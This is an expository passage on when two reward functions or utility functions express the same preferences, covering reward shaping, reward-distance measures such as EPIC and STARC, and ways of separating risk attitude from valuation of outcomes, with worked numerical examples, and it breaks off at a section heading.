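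For example, suppose there is no discounting and an agent can take either one step worth 5 or three steps worth 1, 1 and 4. The three steps have the higher return, 6 against 5. If we subtract 1 from every step, the single step is worth 4 and the three steps are worth 0 + 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent now prefers the single step. Subtracting any amount above ½ reverses the preference. If every trajectory had the same number of steps, the subtraction would not change the agent's preferences.

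With discounting, we can restore the original preferences by adding a further γc/(1 − γ) to the reward at the final step of each trajectory. This equals the discounted sum of the c's the agent would have received at later steps, so every return again rises by c/(1 − γ).

Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme case in *Reward Centering*. A program has to cross a grid to reach a goal and gets a reward of −1 for each step, so it does best by getting there in as few steps as possible. Adding 1 to every reward makes them all zero, so every way of behaving is equally good, including never reaching the goal.

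They also found that adding a constant to every reward can affect how quickly a program learns, even in endless tasks, where it doesn't change the order of policies. In one task, a program decides which incoming jobs to accept for a limited number of servers, and receives a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8 for each job it accepts. They ran five versions, adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action, performed very differently across the five. It has to learn the large shift in every estimate before it can distinguish the small differences between actions. When the algorithm subtracted a running estimate of the average reward, it performed similarly in all five.

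Two programs may behave differently during training even though their reward functions express the same preferences. Comparing their behaviour is a fair test of those preferences only if both have learned to act well.

### Reward functions with the same best behaviour

Engineers often care only about what an agent ends up doing. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest possible expected return. If we only want to preserve the optimal policies, we can change the rewards in many more ways.

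Suppose the kitchen door is open half the time. Setting out then has an expected return of ½·3 = 1.5, so the robot should go. It should also go if the delivery earns any other amount above 8, such as 1,000 instead of 12. But a robot that earns 1,000 has different preferences. A delivery is worth 250 to it after discounting, so it would leave its dock for any chance of a delivery above 0.4%, while the original robot needs a chance of more than a third. In a building where the door is open only one time in five, the original robot should stay at its dock and the other should set out.

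Skalse and colleagues describe exactly which changes to a reward function keep the same actions optimal. For each state, we can choose any number as the new expected return of acting optimally from there. We then set the rewards so that the actions that were optimal before achieve this number on average, and all other actions fall short of it by any amount. Ng, Harada and Russell had shown that only potential shaping and positive scaling keep the same actions optimal in every environment with the same states and actions. The other changes require knowing how the environment works.

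An intermediate standard is to preserve the order of all policies by expected return, not just which ones come first. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), this standard allows positive scaling, potential shaping with any potential, and S′-redistribution. When a step can lead to several states, S′-redistribution raises the reward for reaching some of those states and lowers it for others, while keeping the average the same.

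For example, we could add a reward of −10 when the robot finds the kitchen door open and +10 when it finds it locked. The door is open half the time, so the added reward averages 0, setting out is still worth 1.5, and the robot behaves as before. But a trajectory with a delivery now has a return of ½·(−10) + 3 = −2, and one with a locked door has a return of ½·10 = 5, so the new reward function ranks finding the door locked above delivering a parcel.

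The robot behaves differently under the two sets of rewards when it is moved to the building where the door is open one time in five. Under the original rewards, setting out is worth 0.6 and the robot stays at its dock. Under the new rewards, setting out is worth 0.2·(−2) + 0.8·5 = 3.6, so the robot leaves and usually finds a locked door.

Things can go as badly as one likes. Suppose we want the corridor step to have an average reward of L in the second building without changing its average in the first. If x is the reward for an open door and y the reward for a locked one, we need

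½x + ½y = 0

0.2x + 0.8y = L

For every L, these equations have the solution x = −5L/3 and y = 5L/3. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same holds wherever the probabilities of the two environments differ. A program that learns a reward function in a simulator may therefore find one that gives all the right behaviour there and almost arbitrary behaviour in the real world. The result requires rewards that vary with where a step leads, because a reward that depends only on the state and the action cannot be redistributed among the possible next states.

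Reward functions that express the same preferences over lotteries of trajectories don't have this problem. Changing how often the door is open only changes which lotteries are available, and the two functions rank all of them the same way. They can still rank lotteries differently in a building with a new route, because the steps on that route were unreachable before and each function could assign them any reward.

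### Rankings of trajectories

Many programs learn a reward function by asking people which of two trajectories is better. If people always pick the one with the higher return, their answers reveal only the order of the returns. When events are random, that order is generally not enough to determine which policy has the higher expected return.

Suppose the delivery earned 6 instead of 12. Its return would be 1.5, still above the 1 for staying at the dock and the 0 for a locked door, so both reward functions rank the three trajectories the same way. But if the door is open half the time, setting out is worth 1.5 under the first function and 0.75 under the second. Staying is worth 1 under both, so the robot should set out only under the first.

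We could also ask people to rank parts of trajectories, which reveals much more in some tasks. Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, in which the first action earns 1 and the second earns 1 + γ. Doing the first action twice is then as good as doing the second once, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. Ranking parts would not help with the robot, because every part of every trajectory comes in the same order under both functions. For example, the kitchen step alone has a return of 12 under one function and 6 under the other, and the last two steps together have returns of 6 and 3.

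Oddly, people who make mistakes can be more informative. A common model assumes that a person picks the second of two trajectories with probability

e^(βG₂) / (e^(βG₁) + e^(βG₂))

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, people would prefer the delivery to staying at the dock 88% of the time if the delivery earned 12, but only 62% of the time if it earned 6. The frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the gap. With unlimited answers and a known β, Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of complete trajectories fix every reachable reward up to potential shaping with equal starting potentials. They warn that this relies heavily on the exact form of the mistakes. If people misjudge some kinds of trajectory more than others, the method will read their confusion as a fact about their values.

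### When scale matters

Doubling every reward never changes an agent's preferences over lotteries, but it can change how often the agent acts on them. Some agents choose actions at random, with better actions more likely. Under the softmax rule, an action's probability is proportional to exp(β × advantage), where the advantage is the action's expected return minus that of following the optimal policy.

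If the door is open two times in three, setting out is worth 2 and staying is worth 1. With β = 1, the robot sets out with probability

e² / (e² + e¹) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73

If we double all the rewards, the difference between the expected returns doubles from 1 to 2, and the probability rises to 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Adding the same number to both expected returns would leave the probability unchanged, because the difference between them would stay the same.

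Doubling β has the same effect as doubling the rewards. An observer who sees the robot start setting out more often can't tell whether its rewards have grown or its choices have become less random. The same ambiguity affects attempts to estimate the scale of a language model's utilities from its choices.

The table shows which changes preserve what, in a fixed environment. "Equal shaping" means potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state.

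| What must stay the same | Equal shaping | Other shaping | Positive scaling | S′-redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every return | Only if the starting potential is 0 | No | No | No |
| Preferences over lotteries | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Order of policies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Softmax choice probabilities | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Optimal policies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last three rows allow more kinds of change than the row for lotteries in one respect, since they don't depend on how a change affects the returns of individual trajectories. Only the row for lotteries corresponds to cardinal sameness.

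### A test for two reward functions

To test whether two reward functions express the same preferences, we have to remove any potential shaping before we compare their scale. One way is to choose any policy as a baseline and work out V(s), its expected return from each state s, under each reward function. We then replace every reward by

R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

which measures how much better the step turned out than the baseline policy's average. Potential shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), and this exactly cancels the change in the reward.

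In the baseline, the robot sets out every time and the door is open half the time. Under the robot's original rewards, V is 12 in the kitchen, 3 in the corridor and 1.5 at the dock. The reward for the step from the corridor to the kitchen becomes 0 + ½·12 − 3 = 3. Under the shaped rewards, V is 4, −3 and −0.5, and the reward for the same step becomes −2 + ½·4 + 3 = 3. The rewards for the other four steps also match.

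If one adjusted function is a positive multiple a of the other on every reachable step, the original functions differ only by scaling and potential shaping. With several starting states, we also have to check that V₂ − a·V₁ is the same at each of them, where V₁ and V₂ are the baseline's expected returns under the two functions.

### Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

Researchers have also developed measures of the distance between reward functions, designed to ignore changes that don't affect preferences. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, the first widely used one. EPIC converts each reward function to a standard form shared by all its potential-shaped versions, then computes the correlation between the two standard forms over a sample of steps. A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, and a correlation of 0 gives a distance of about 0.7.

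EPIC ignores a constant added to every step's reward. This is right for endless tasks, but in tasks that end, the constant can change which path is better. One step worth 5 has a lower total than three steps worth 1, 1 and 4, but a higher total if 1 is subtracted from every step. EPIC can still give the original and changed reward functions a distance of 0. The distance also depends on which steps are in the sample, and a few extreme rewards can dominate it, as extreme utilities can.

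Researchers have since tried to improve on this. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposed DARD, which uses information about how the environment works to remove shaping. The STARC measures, which Skalse and Abate use, remove both potential shaping and S′-redistribution and then rescale. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a small distance under either EPIC or STARC guarantees that optimising one reward function instead of the other loses little reward. A large STARC distance also means that the loss could be large, while a large EPIC distance guarantees nothing. However, STARC measures differences in how reward functions order policies, not in preferences over lotteries. Because it ignores S′-redistribution, it would give a distance of 0 between the reward functions of the original robot and the one that prefers a locked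 door.

All these measures work best when the harmless differences are potential shaping. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) introduced another measure, SRRD, for samples that contain only a small share of the possible steps. With pure potential shaping, SRRD performed best, followed by DARD, EPIC and a direct comparison that removes no shaping. With more random noise in the rewards, every measure got worse, until SRRD, DARD and EPIC did no better than the direct comparison.

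Each of these distances compares two reward functions, but often nobody has written down the correct one. Muslimani and colleagues instead compare a reward function's ranking of trajectories with a person's. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Positive scaling doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does potential shaping if all the comparisons share the same starting probabilities.

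In one example, a self-driving car has a return of 10 for a safe journey, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe journey and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of options and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Without the gamble, the rankings would agree on every pair and the coefficient would be 1. The reward function would rank staying parked above the gamble only if the return of a crash were below −90.

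In a test of the coefficient, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between two reward functions for a simple simulated task. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. This is encouraging, but the study was small, and the "expert" ranking came from the task's own scoring rule, not from a person. The ranking also covered only 12 single trajectories, with no gambles between them, so even a perfect coefficient would have shown only ordinal agreement.

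It's not clear how well reward distances predict performance in practice. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined four methods that revise a reward function over several rounds, using simulated robot tasks with reference reward functions. The revisions did not bring the rewards closer to the reference by EPIC distance, and closeness did not predict how well the trained agents scored. The rank correlation was −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on the other, although it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks. This doesn't contradict EPIC's guarantee, which matters mainly when the distance is close to 0. Very different reward functions can lead to equally good behaviour on a benchmark's tasks. For example, the robots that earn 12 and 1,000 for a delivery behave equally well when the door is open half the time.

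## How to tell a changed risk attitude from a changed valuation of outcomes

Suppose an agent used to accept a coin toss in which it would win $110 or lose $100, and now it refuses. It may have become more cautious, or extra money may matter less to it than before. It may also have become poorer or started to distrust the coin. We should check for the last two causes first, because neither involves a change in its utility function.

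### Changed circumstances and changed beliefs

Suppose the agent's utility is the natural logarithm of its wealth. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the amounts, so at a wealth of w it accepts the toss if

(w + 110)·(w − 100) > w²

At $5,000 the left side is 25,039,000 and the right side is 25,000,000, so the agent accepts. At $500 the left side is 244,000 and the right side is 250,000, so it refuses. The inequality simplifies to w > 1,100. An agent whose wealth falls from $5,000 to $500 will therefore start to refuse the toss even though its utility function has not changed.

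The rescaling test works here only if the outcomes are levels of wealth. Suppose we instead list them as losing $100, no change and winning $110, and set the utility of the loss at 0 and the win at 1. "No change" then has a rescaled utility of 0.48 when the agent has $5,000 and 0.53 when it has $500. This looks like a change in preferences only because "winning $110" leaves out the agent's final wealth, which is $5,110 in one case and $610 in the other. For a fair comparison, we could give the poorer agent $4,500 and offer the toss again.

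Becoming richer doesn't always lead people to take more risk, even if their aversion to risk falls as their income grows. Mirman and Santugini (2013), in *Changing Income in an Uncertain Environment*, studied a person who spends part of her income now and invests the rest at an uncertain return. A higher income gives her more to invest. But she may be investing partly as a cushion against a poor return, and she needs less of one as she becomes less risk averse. The amount she invests can therefore rise or fall.

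The agent may also now think it is less likely to win. With $5,000 and logarithmic utility, it refuses the toss if it puts its chance of winning below 48.1%, so even a slight suspicion about the coin is enough to make it refuse. One check is to offer two tosses, one that pays on heads and one that pays on tails. The agent must think at least one side has an even chance or better, so if it refuses both, a suspicion that the coin is biased can't be the reason, though it might still suspect that the person tossing the coin will cheat. Choices between bets on events such as rain may not separate beliefs from values, so it is better to use dice or coins instead.

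### Why expected utility puts all risk aversion into one curve

Suppose we have ruled out both causes, and the agent prefers $50 for sure to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it maximises expected utility, u($50) must be greater than the average of u($0) and u($100), which means that

u($50) − u($0) > u($100) − u($50)

Expected utility always weights utilities by their probabilities, and both probabilities in the gamble are one half, so an agent that takes the gamble and one that refuses it can differ only in u. Whatever the reason for the refusal, it appears as curvature in u, which the Arrow–Pratt coefficient measures.

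In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak compares two people who both prefer the $50. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of $50 than risk having nothing. Expected utility theory represents both people's preferences with the same kind of utility curve.

Giving Bob the same curve as Alice is a mistake if utility is supposed to measure how much he values money. If utility only represents preferences, they can share a curve, since this one choice doesn't distinguish them. Buchak replies that the theory still has a problem, because a curve that explains why Bob refuses one gamble also constrains his choices about other gambles.

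The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 how bad these consequences can be. Suppose an expected utility maximiser refuses to toss a coin to win $110 or lose $100 at every level of wealth, and its utility function never gets steeper as wealth rises. Then the next $110 must add less utility than the last $100 did. Each of the next 110 dollars adds at least u′(w + 110), where u′ is the slope of u, and each of the last 100 added at most u′(w − 100). So

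110·u′(w + 110) < 100·u′(w − 100)

and the slope falls by at least one eleventh each time wealth rises by $210. These falls compound. Even an unlimited gain is worth less than 210·(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310 times as much as one more dollar is worth now. Going the other way, the slope rises by at least a tenth for every $210 lost, so losing $1,680 costs the agent at least 2,401 times the present value of a dollar. It would therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 no matter how much it stood to win. Rabin's more careful version brings the loss down to $1,000.

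This result doesn't apply to an agent with logarithmic utility, which accepts the original toss once it has more than $1,100. But a similar result holds for an agent that refuses small gambles only below some level of wealth. If it turns down an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 whenever it has less than $350,000, then at $340,000 it must also turn down an even chance of winning $635,670 or losing $4,000. Few people would refuse that larger gamble. If many people do refuse the small ones, something other than the curvature of u must explain at least part of their caution.

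### Comparing utility with strength of preference

One way to distinguish Alice from Bob is to ask how much each values the money when no risk is involved. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, compare the utility function u, which comes from choices between lotteries, with a strength-of-preference function v. In their example, someone is indifferent between three oranges for sure and an even chance of eight oranges or none. The gamble averages four oranges, so by the usual definition she is risk averse. But if going from no oranges to three matters as much to her as going from three to eight, then she values three oranges halfway between none and eight, and her choice shows only that later oranges matter less to her than earlier ones.

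To separate the two influences, write u as a function of v:

u(x) = f(v(x))

If f is a straight line, u is a positive affine transformation of v, and the person's valuation of the outcomes fully explains her attitude to risk. If f bends downwards, she is more cautious than her valuation explains. Dyer and Sarin measure the bend by −f″/f′, which is the Arrow–Pratt formula with f in place of u and v in place of money. They call this relative risk aversion, but "relative" means relative to strength of preference, not to wealth.

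Differentiating u(x) = f(v(x)) twice shows how the pieces fit together. The slope of u is f′·v′, and its rate of change is f″·(v′)² + f′·v″. Dividing the second by the first and changing the sign gives

−u″/u′ = −v″/v′ + v′·(−f″/f′)

The left side is ordinary risk aversion. The first term on the right measures how quickly additional money loses value for the person, and the second measures how cautious she is beyond that. Suppose u is ln x and v is √x. Since ln x = 2 ln √x, the function f is 2 ln v. At a wealth of $100, the left side is 0.01 and each term on the right is 0.005, so half of her risk aversion comes from how she values money and half from her attitude to risk.

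The split can also show a risk attitude that isn't visible in u alone. Someone who always takes the gamble with the higher average payment has a straight utility function for money and seems indifferent to risk. But if her strength of preference is v(x) = √x, then f(v) must be v², which bends upwards. She values each extra dollar less than the one before but gambles as if she valued them all equally, so in Dyer and Sarin's terms she seeks risk.

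If we measure v in a different unit, −f″/f′ changes, but its sign and its product with v′ do not. We can therefore call someone relatively risk averse without choosing a unit, but to compare the size of −f″/f′ before and after a change, we need to measure v in the same unit both times.

We can make the same comparison without calculus. For any two amounts, we find the amount that the person considers halfway between them in strength of preference, and compare it with the sure amount that she finds as good as an even chance of either. With no oranges and eight oranges, the halfway point was three. If she finds two sure oranges as good as the gamble, she is relatively risk averse. If it takes three and a half to match the gamble, she is relatively risk seeking, even though that is still less than the gamble's average of four.

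Bouyssou and Vansnick used this idea to settle part of the dispute between Allais and the defenders of expected utility. Allais maintained that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, if one existed, had to be the same as the strength-of-preference function. Bouyssou and Vansnick assume that people can compare strengths of preference between lotteries as well as between sure outcomes. They prove that the two functions then coincide exactly when a person regards an even chance of any two prizes, which may themselves be lotteries, as halfway between them. This is an extra condition that a person may not meet, and they reject Allais's claim that it always holds.

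Measuring v is the weak point of the method. We can't use lotteries, since inferring v from them assumes that f is straight, and whether it is straight is what we want to find out. Asking what people would pay for each improvement has the same drawback as it did for Suppes's housewife. We can still ask people directly to compare improvements or rate outcomes, but Dyer and Sarin admit that nobody can verify the answers by observing choices.

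### Comparing only agents who rank sure outcomes alike

When outcomes differ in more than one way, a person may refuse a gamble for reasons that have nothing to do with risk. Suppose two people can each take two loaves of bread and two bottles of wine, or toss a coin to get either four or five loaves, with one bottle in both cases. The first person mainly wants bread and prefers either result of the toss to the sure option. The second mainly wants wine and prefers the sure option to either result, so he will refuse the toss however much he enjoys gambling.

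For this reason Kihlstrom and Mirman (1974), in *Risk aversion with many commodities*, compared risk aversion only between people who rank all sure outcomes in the same order. One person's utility function is then φ(U), where U is the other's and φ is some increasing function. If φ is concave, meaning its slope never increases, the person with φ(U) is at least as risk averse as the other. To compare one agent at two times, we check whether it still ranks the sure outcomes in the same order. If it doesn't, its tastes have changed, and we can't say in general that it has become more or less risk averse.

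Even agents that pass this check may not be comparable. In the rescaling test, outcomes A, B, C and D have utilities 0, 40, 70 and 100 under u, and 0, 70, 80 and 100 under w, so both functions rank them in the same order. The function φ that turns u into w rises by 70 as u goes from 0 to 40, by 10 as u goes from 40 to 70, and by 20 as u goes from 70 to 100. It is not concave, because it rises more steeply over the last interval than over the one before. An agent with utilities w needs an 80% chance of D to give up C for a gamble between A and D, while an agent with utilities u needs only 70%. For a gamble between B and D, the agent with w needs only a 33% chance of D, while the agent with u needs 50%. A change from u to w would therefore make the agent more cautious about some gambles and bolder about others.

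Kihlstrom and Mirman's condition requires people to rank outcomes in the same order, but allows them to differ in how much more they want one outcome than another. Everyone who prefers more money to less ranks sums of money in the same order, so Alice and Bob both meet the condition, and it doesn't distinguish them. The function φ combines any change in v with any change in f.

### A separate function for risk

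Other theories change the formula for combining utilities with probabilities. The economist John Quiggin proposed one, anticipated utility, in 1982, and Buchak has developed a version called risk-weighted expected utility.

Expected utility can be written as the utility of a gamble's worse outcome plus the possible improvement, weighted by its probability. Buchak replaces the probability p with r(p), where r is the agent's risk function. A gamble that gives the better outcome with probability p is then worth

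u(worse) + r(p)·[u(better) − u(worse)]

The function r gives 0 for a probability of 0 and 1 for a probability of 1, and it never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of improvement gets a weight of one quarter. For someone who values each dollar equally, an even chance of $100 or nothing is then worth $25, so she prefers $50 for sure, as Bob does.

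With more than two outcomes, we start with the worst and add each further improvement, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that much. Suppose a gamble pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. The chance of at least $2 is ½ and the chance of $4 is ¼, so its value is

u($1) + r(½)·[u($2) − u($1)] + r(¼)·[u($4) − u($2)]

With r(p) = p² and each extra dollar valued equally, this comes to 1 + ¼·1 + 1/16·2 = $1.375, compared with an average payment of $2.

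This formula avoids Rabin's problem. With the same r and a utility function that is linear in money, an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 is worth −$100 + ¼ · $210 = −$47.50, so the agent refuses it at every level of wealth. The agent will still risk $1,000 on a coin toss if it can win more than $3,000.

The formula also fits the choices that Allais found. People choose between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million, with nothing otherwise. They also choose between $1 million for sure and a gamble that gives an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most prefer the 10% chance of $5 million in the first pair and the sure $1 million in the second. If u($0) = 0, expected utility would require

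0.1·u($5m) > 0.11·u($1m)

to explain the first preference, and the opposite inequality to explain the second. No utility function can satisfy both.

Now let r(p) = p², and let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. The 10% chance of $5 million has a value of 0.01·2 = 0.02, more than the 0.0121 for the 11% chance of $1 million. In the second pair, the gamble gives a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so its value is 0.9801·1 + 0.01·1 = 0.9901, less than the 1 for the sure million. Raising the chance of $1 million from 99% to 100% adds almost 0.02, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021.

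Both preferences hold with this r as long as the utility of $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99 times that of $1 million. If the agent valued every dollar equally, the ratio would be 5 and it would choose the gamble over the sure million. So r(p) = p² explains Allais's choices only if the utility function is also nonlinear.

Buchak shows that the two preferences are compatible only if

r(0.11) − r(0.1) < 1 − r(0.99)

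She concludes that r must be convex, meaning that its slope never decreases. This doesn't follow, because the inequality compares only two small parts of the curve. A function that is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between can also satisfy it, and experiments on people usually find that shape.

### How choices determine the risk function

Adding a function to a theory makes it easier to fit any set of choices, so we need to know whether choices can determine r and u separately. Buchak gives axioms under which an agent's preferences determine its probabilities and risk function uniquely, and u up to a positive affine transformation. We can therefore compare two agents who satisfy these axioms by applying the rescaling test to their utility functions and comparing their risk functions directly, since r has no free zero or unit.

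The method relies on gambles in which r cancels out. Suppose a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and $150 on tails is as good to someone as one that pays $0 on heads and $170 on tails. Heads gives the worse result in both, so it has a weight of 1 − r(½), and tails has a weight of r(½). Therefore

(1 − r(½))·[u($10) − u($0)] = r(½)·[u($170) − u($150)]

Suppose she is also indifferent if we raise the heads payments from $10 and $0 to $110 and $100. Heads is still the worse result, so the weights and the right side of the equation stay the same. Therefore, u($110) − u($100) equals u($10) − u($0), whatever r(½) is.

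If the tails payments are now lowered to $50 and $70, tails is still the better side when heads pays $10 or $0, but it becomes the worse side when heads pays $110 or $100, and its weight changes. If u is a straight line, the person's first indifference implies that r(½) is one third. She then prefers $100 on heads and $70 on tails to $110 and $50, because an extra $20 on the worse side is worth 13.3 to her and an extra $10 on the better side only 3.3. An expected utility maximiser who was indifferent in the three other cases would have to be indifferent here too. Expected utility requires a trade between heads and tails to be equally good whichever side pays more, while Buchak's axioms require this only when the same side pays more throughout.

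This person's choices between these tosses could also come from pessimistic beliefs. Someone who expected the side with the worse prize to come up two times in three on every fair coin would choose the same way. One of Buchak's axioms gives the agent a stable set of probabilities. If the agent would rather have a better prize depend on one event than another, it must have the same preference for every other pair of prizes. Buchak takes this as a reason to read the agent's beliefs from those probabilities and not from r. It is a good reason, but it doesn't rule out pessimism. Asking people how likely they think heads is, before telling them what it pays, would help to distinguish pessimism from a risk attitude.

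### Two explanations for one refusal

To compare the possible explanations, suppose that Mia and Noor both started with the same preferences as the agent that began with utilities of 0 for A, 0.4 for B and 1 for D. They preferred a gamble with equal chances of A and D to getting B for sure, but both now refuse the gamble.

Mia's utilities are the same as before, but her risk function has changed from p to p². The gamble is now worth 0.25 to her, less than B's 0.4. More generally, a chance p of D is worth p², so she prefers it to B when p is above √0.4, or about 0.632. Noor still maximises expected utility, but her utility for B has risen to 0.632, so she also prefers the gamble when p is above 0.632. The two will make the same choice between B and any gamble on D or A, so we cannot tell from these choices which change took place.

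A coin toss between A and B doesn't distinguish Mia from Noor either, because both value it the same as a 31.6% chance of D. For Mia, the coin toss is worth ¼·0.4 = 0.1, and the chance of D is worth 0.316², which is also 0.1. For Noor, both are worth 0.316, since ½·0.632 = 0.316. Their valuations would still match if the chance of B changed, because Mia's squaring of the probabilities and Noor's square root of B's utility have matching effects whenever A is the worst result.

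To tell Mia and Noor apart, we need a gamble in which B is the worst result. An even chance of B or D is worth 0.4 + ¼·0.6 = 0.55 to Mia. A 78% chance of D, otherwise A, is worth 0.78², or about 0.61, so she prefers it. To Noor, the even chance is worth ½·0.632 + ½·1 = 0.816, which is more than the 0.78 she assigns to the other gamble, so she takes the even chance. Replacing 78% with any other chance between 74.2% and 81.6% would also separate them.

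Mia's answers are inconsistent with expected utility. If we assume she maximizes expected utility, her choices between B and gambles on D imply that B's utility is 0.632. But she finds an even chance of B or D as good as a 74.2% chance of D, which implies that B's utility is 0.483. Noor's answers give 0.632 both times. Measuring the same utility in two ways is therefore a simple test of whether a change in u alone can explain a refusal. If the results differ, we need more questions to determine r, because many combinations of r and u fit so few answers.

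Greater caution could also explain Noor's choices. Suppose a third person, Omar, still wants B as much as before, so his strength-of-preference function v still assigns it 0.4. But he has become more cautious in Dyer and Sarin's sense, and his utility is now the square root of v. His utility for B is therefore √0.4, or about 0.632, the same as Noor's.

| | Strength of preference for B | Utility of B | Risk function | Chance of D as good as B | Chance of D as good as an even chance of B or D |
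|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.4 | 0.4 | p | 40% | 70% |
| Mia | 0.4 | 0.4 | p² | 63.2% | 74.2% |
| Noor | 0.632 | 0.632 | p | 63.2% | 81.6% |
| Omar | 0.4 | 0.632 | p | 63.2% | 81.6% |

Noor and Omar maximise expected utility with the same utilities, so they agree about every lottery over A, B and D. We can tell them apart only by asking about sure outcomes, for example whether going from A to B would be a bigger improvement than going from B to D. Noor would say yes and Omar would say no. Choices between lotteries can therefore reveal a change in risk attitude that violates the independence axiom, like Mia's, but not one that obeys it, like Omar's.

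### What experiments on people have found

Cases like Omar's, in which utility and strength of preference differ, seem to be common. Soon after Dyer and Sarin introduced their measure, Keller compared the two functions in 29 cases and found that they were the same in only three. Ten cases showed relative risk aversion, so that was not the general rule either.

Keller also found that a person's relative risk attitude differed from one attribute to another, which counts against Dyer and Sarin's conjecture that it is the same whatever the choice is about. The conjecture would have been useful, because someone buying a car may be able to answer questions about lotteries over its price but not over its appearance. If f were the same for both, we could work it out from her answers about price and use it to convert her strength of preference for appearances into utilities.

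A larger field study, *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference*, measured u and v for 253 farmers who faced uncertain prices. An exponential relation between u and v, in which −f″/f′ is the same at every price, fitted the answers clearly better than a straight line. Farmers differed greatly in how cautious they were, and most were risk seeking once the study accounted for how they valued the money.

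These results may not show that people's attitudes to risk bend their utility functions, as Omar's does, because the classic comparisons all assumed expected utility, according to *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007). An analysis that assumes expected utility attributes any reweighting of probabilities to the shape of u. Suppose someone values every dollar equally and has the risk function p². She finds $25 as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing, so an expected utility analysis puts $25 halfway between $0 and $100 on her utility scale, while her strength of preference puts it a quarter of the way up. The two functions would appear to differ even though her utility function and her strength-of-preference function are both straight lines.

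Abdellaoui and colleagues tested this with 50 economics students near Paris, excluding three who gave erratic answers. To measure utility from risky choices, they first asked each student for an amount t₁ that would make two gambles equally good. One gamble offered a one-third chance of t₁ and a two-thirds chance of 1,000 francs, and the other offered a one-third chance of 5,000 francs and a two-thirds chance of 2,000. The experimenters then replaced the 5,000 francs with t₁ to find a new amount t₂, and so on up to t₆. Each step adds the same utility whatever weight a student gives to a one-third chance, because the weights cancel out. The first three amounts averaged 8,048, 11,002 and 14,244 francs.

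The students also judged strength of preference without gambles. They named the amount that would be as big an improvement over t₁ as t₁ was over 5,000 francs, then repeated this for further steps. The second and third steps averaged 11,482 and 15,076 francs, about 4% and 6% above the amounts from the risky choices. None of the differences between the two methods was statistically significant (p-values from 0.12 to 0.21).

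The students may have used the same rule of thumb for both kinds of question. As a check, 34 of them also named sure amounts that they found as good as various gambles. The utilities calculated from these answers under expected utility agreed with the other two methods when the gambles gave a one-third chance of the better prize, but clearly differed when the chance was two thirds (p = 0.001). For example, the students found about 13,300 francs as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of t₆ and a one-third chance of 5,000 francs. Under expected utility, the utility of 13,300 francs is therefore two thirds of the way from that of 5,000 francs to that of t₆, but interpolating between the average amounts from the first method places it only about 45% of the way.

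The experimenters then applied prospect theory, which for gambles like these uses Buchak's formula with a weighting function in place of r. Earlier studies had found that people on average give a one-third chance a weight of about one third, but a two-thirds chance a weight of only about 0.51. With these weights, 13,300 francs has a utility of 0.51 instead of 0.67, and the four sets of utilities no longer differ significantly (p = 0.6).

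If this result holds generally, most people who depart from expected utility are more like Mia than Omar. Once we remove the effect of the weights, their utility function matches how strongly they want the outcomes, and the rest of their risk attitude lies in how they treat probabilities. We could then use carefully chosen gambles, rather than introspection, to tell a changed attitude to risk from a changed valuation.

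The evidence isn't strong enough to assume this. Failing to find a difference among 47 people doesn't show that there is none, especially when the strength-of-preference amounts were somewhat higher on average. The weights came from other people's choices, and the experimenters applied the same ones to every student. The students received a fixed 150 francs, so none of the large sums was real. Abdellaoui and colleagues also suggest that the method for risky choices may lead people to think about strength of preference, because they have to balance one improvement against another.

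Detecting a change in one person is harder still. Abdellaoui and colleagues found no significant results for individual students because the answers were too noisy. The study of farmers measured the same people in two consecutive years and found no significant change in their attitudes to risk, after allowing for strength of preference. But the correlation between the two years was low, so a farmer who looked cautious in the first year might well look bold in the second. Some farmers may have changed, but an experimenter would have to measure each one several times within the same year to know how much of the difference was noise.

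## Whether a change in risk attitude alone is a change of values

Better measurements would let us distinguish people who have become more cautious from people who have come to want different things, but we still would not know whether becoming more cautious is itself a change of values.

Suppose we know why Mia, Noor and Omar now choose B over the gamble between A and D. Noor has come to want B more, so her values have changed. Mia and Omar want the outcomes as much as before and have only become more cautious. Mia's caution comes from her risk function, while Omar's still obeys expected utility theory. Have their values changed too?

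### Utility as a summary of choices

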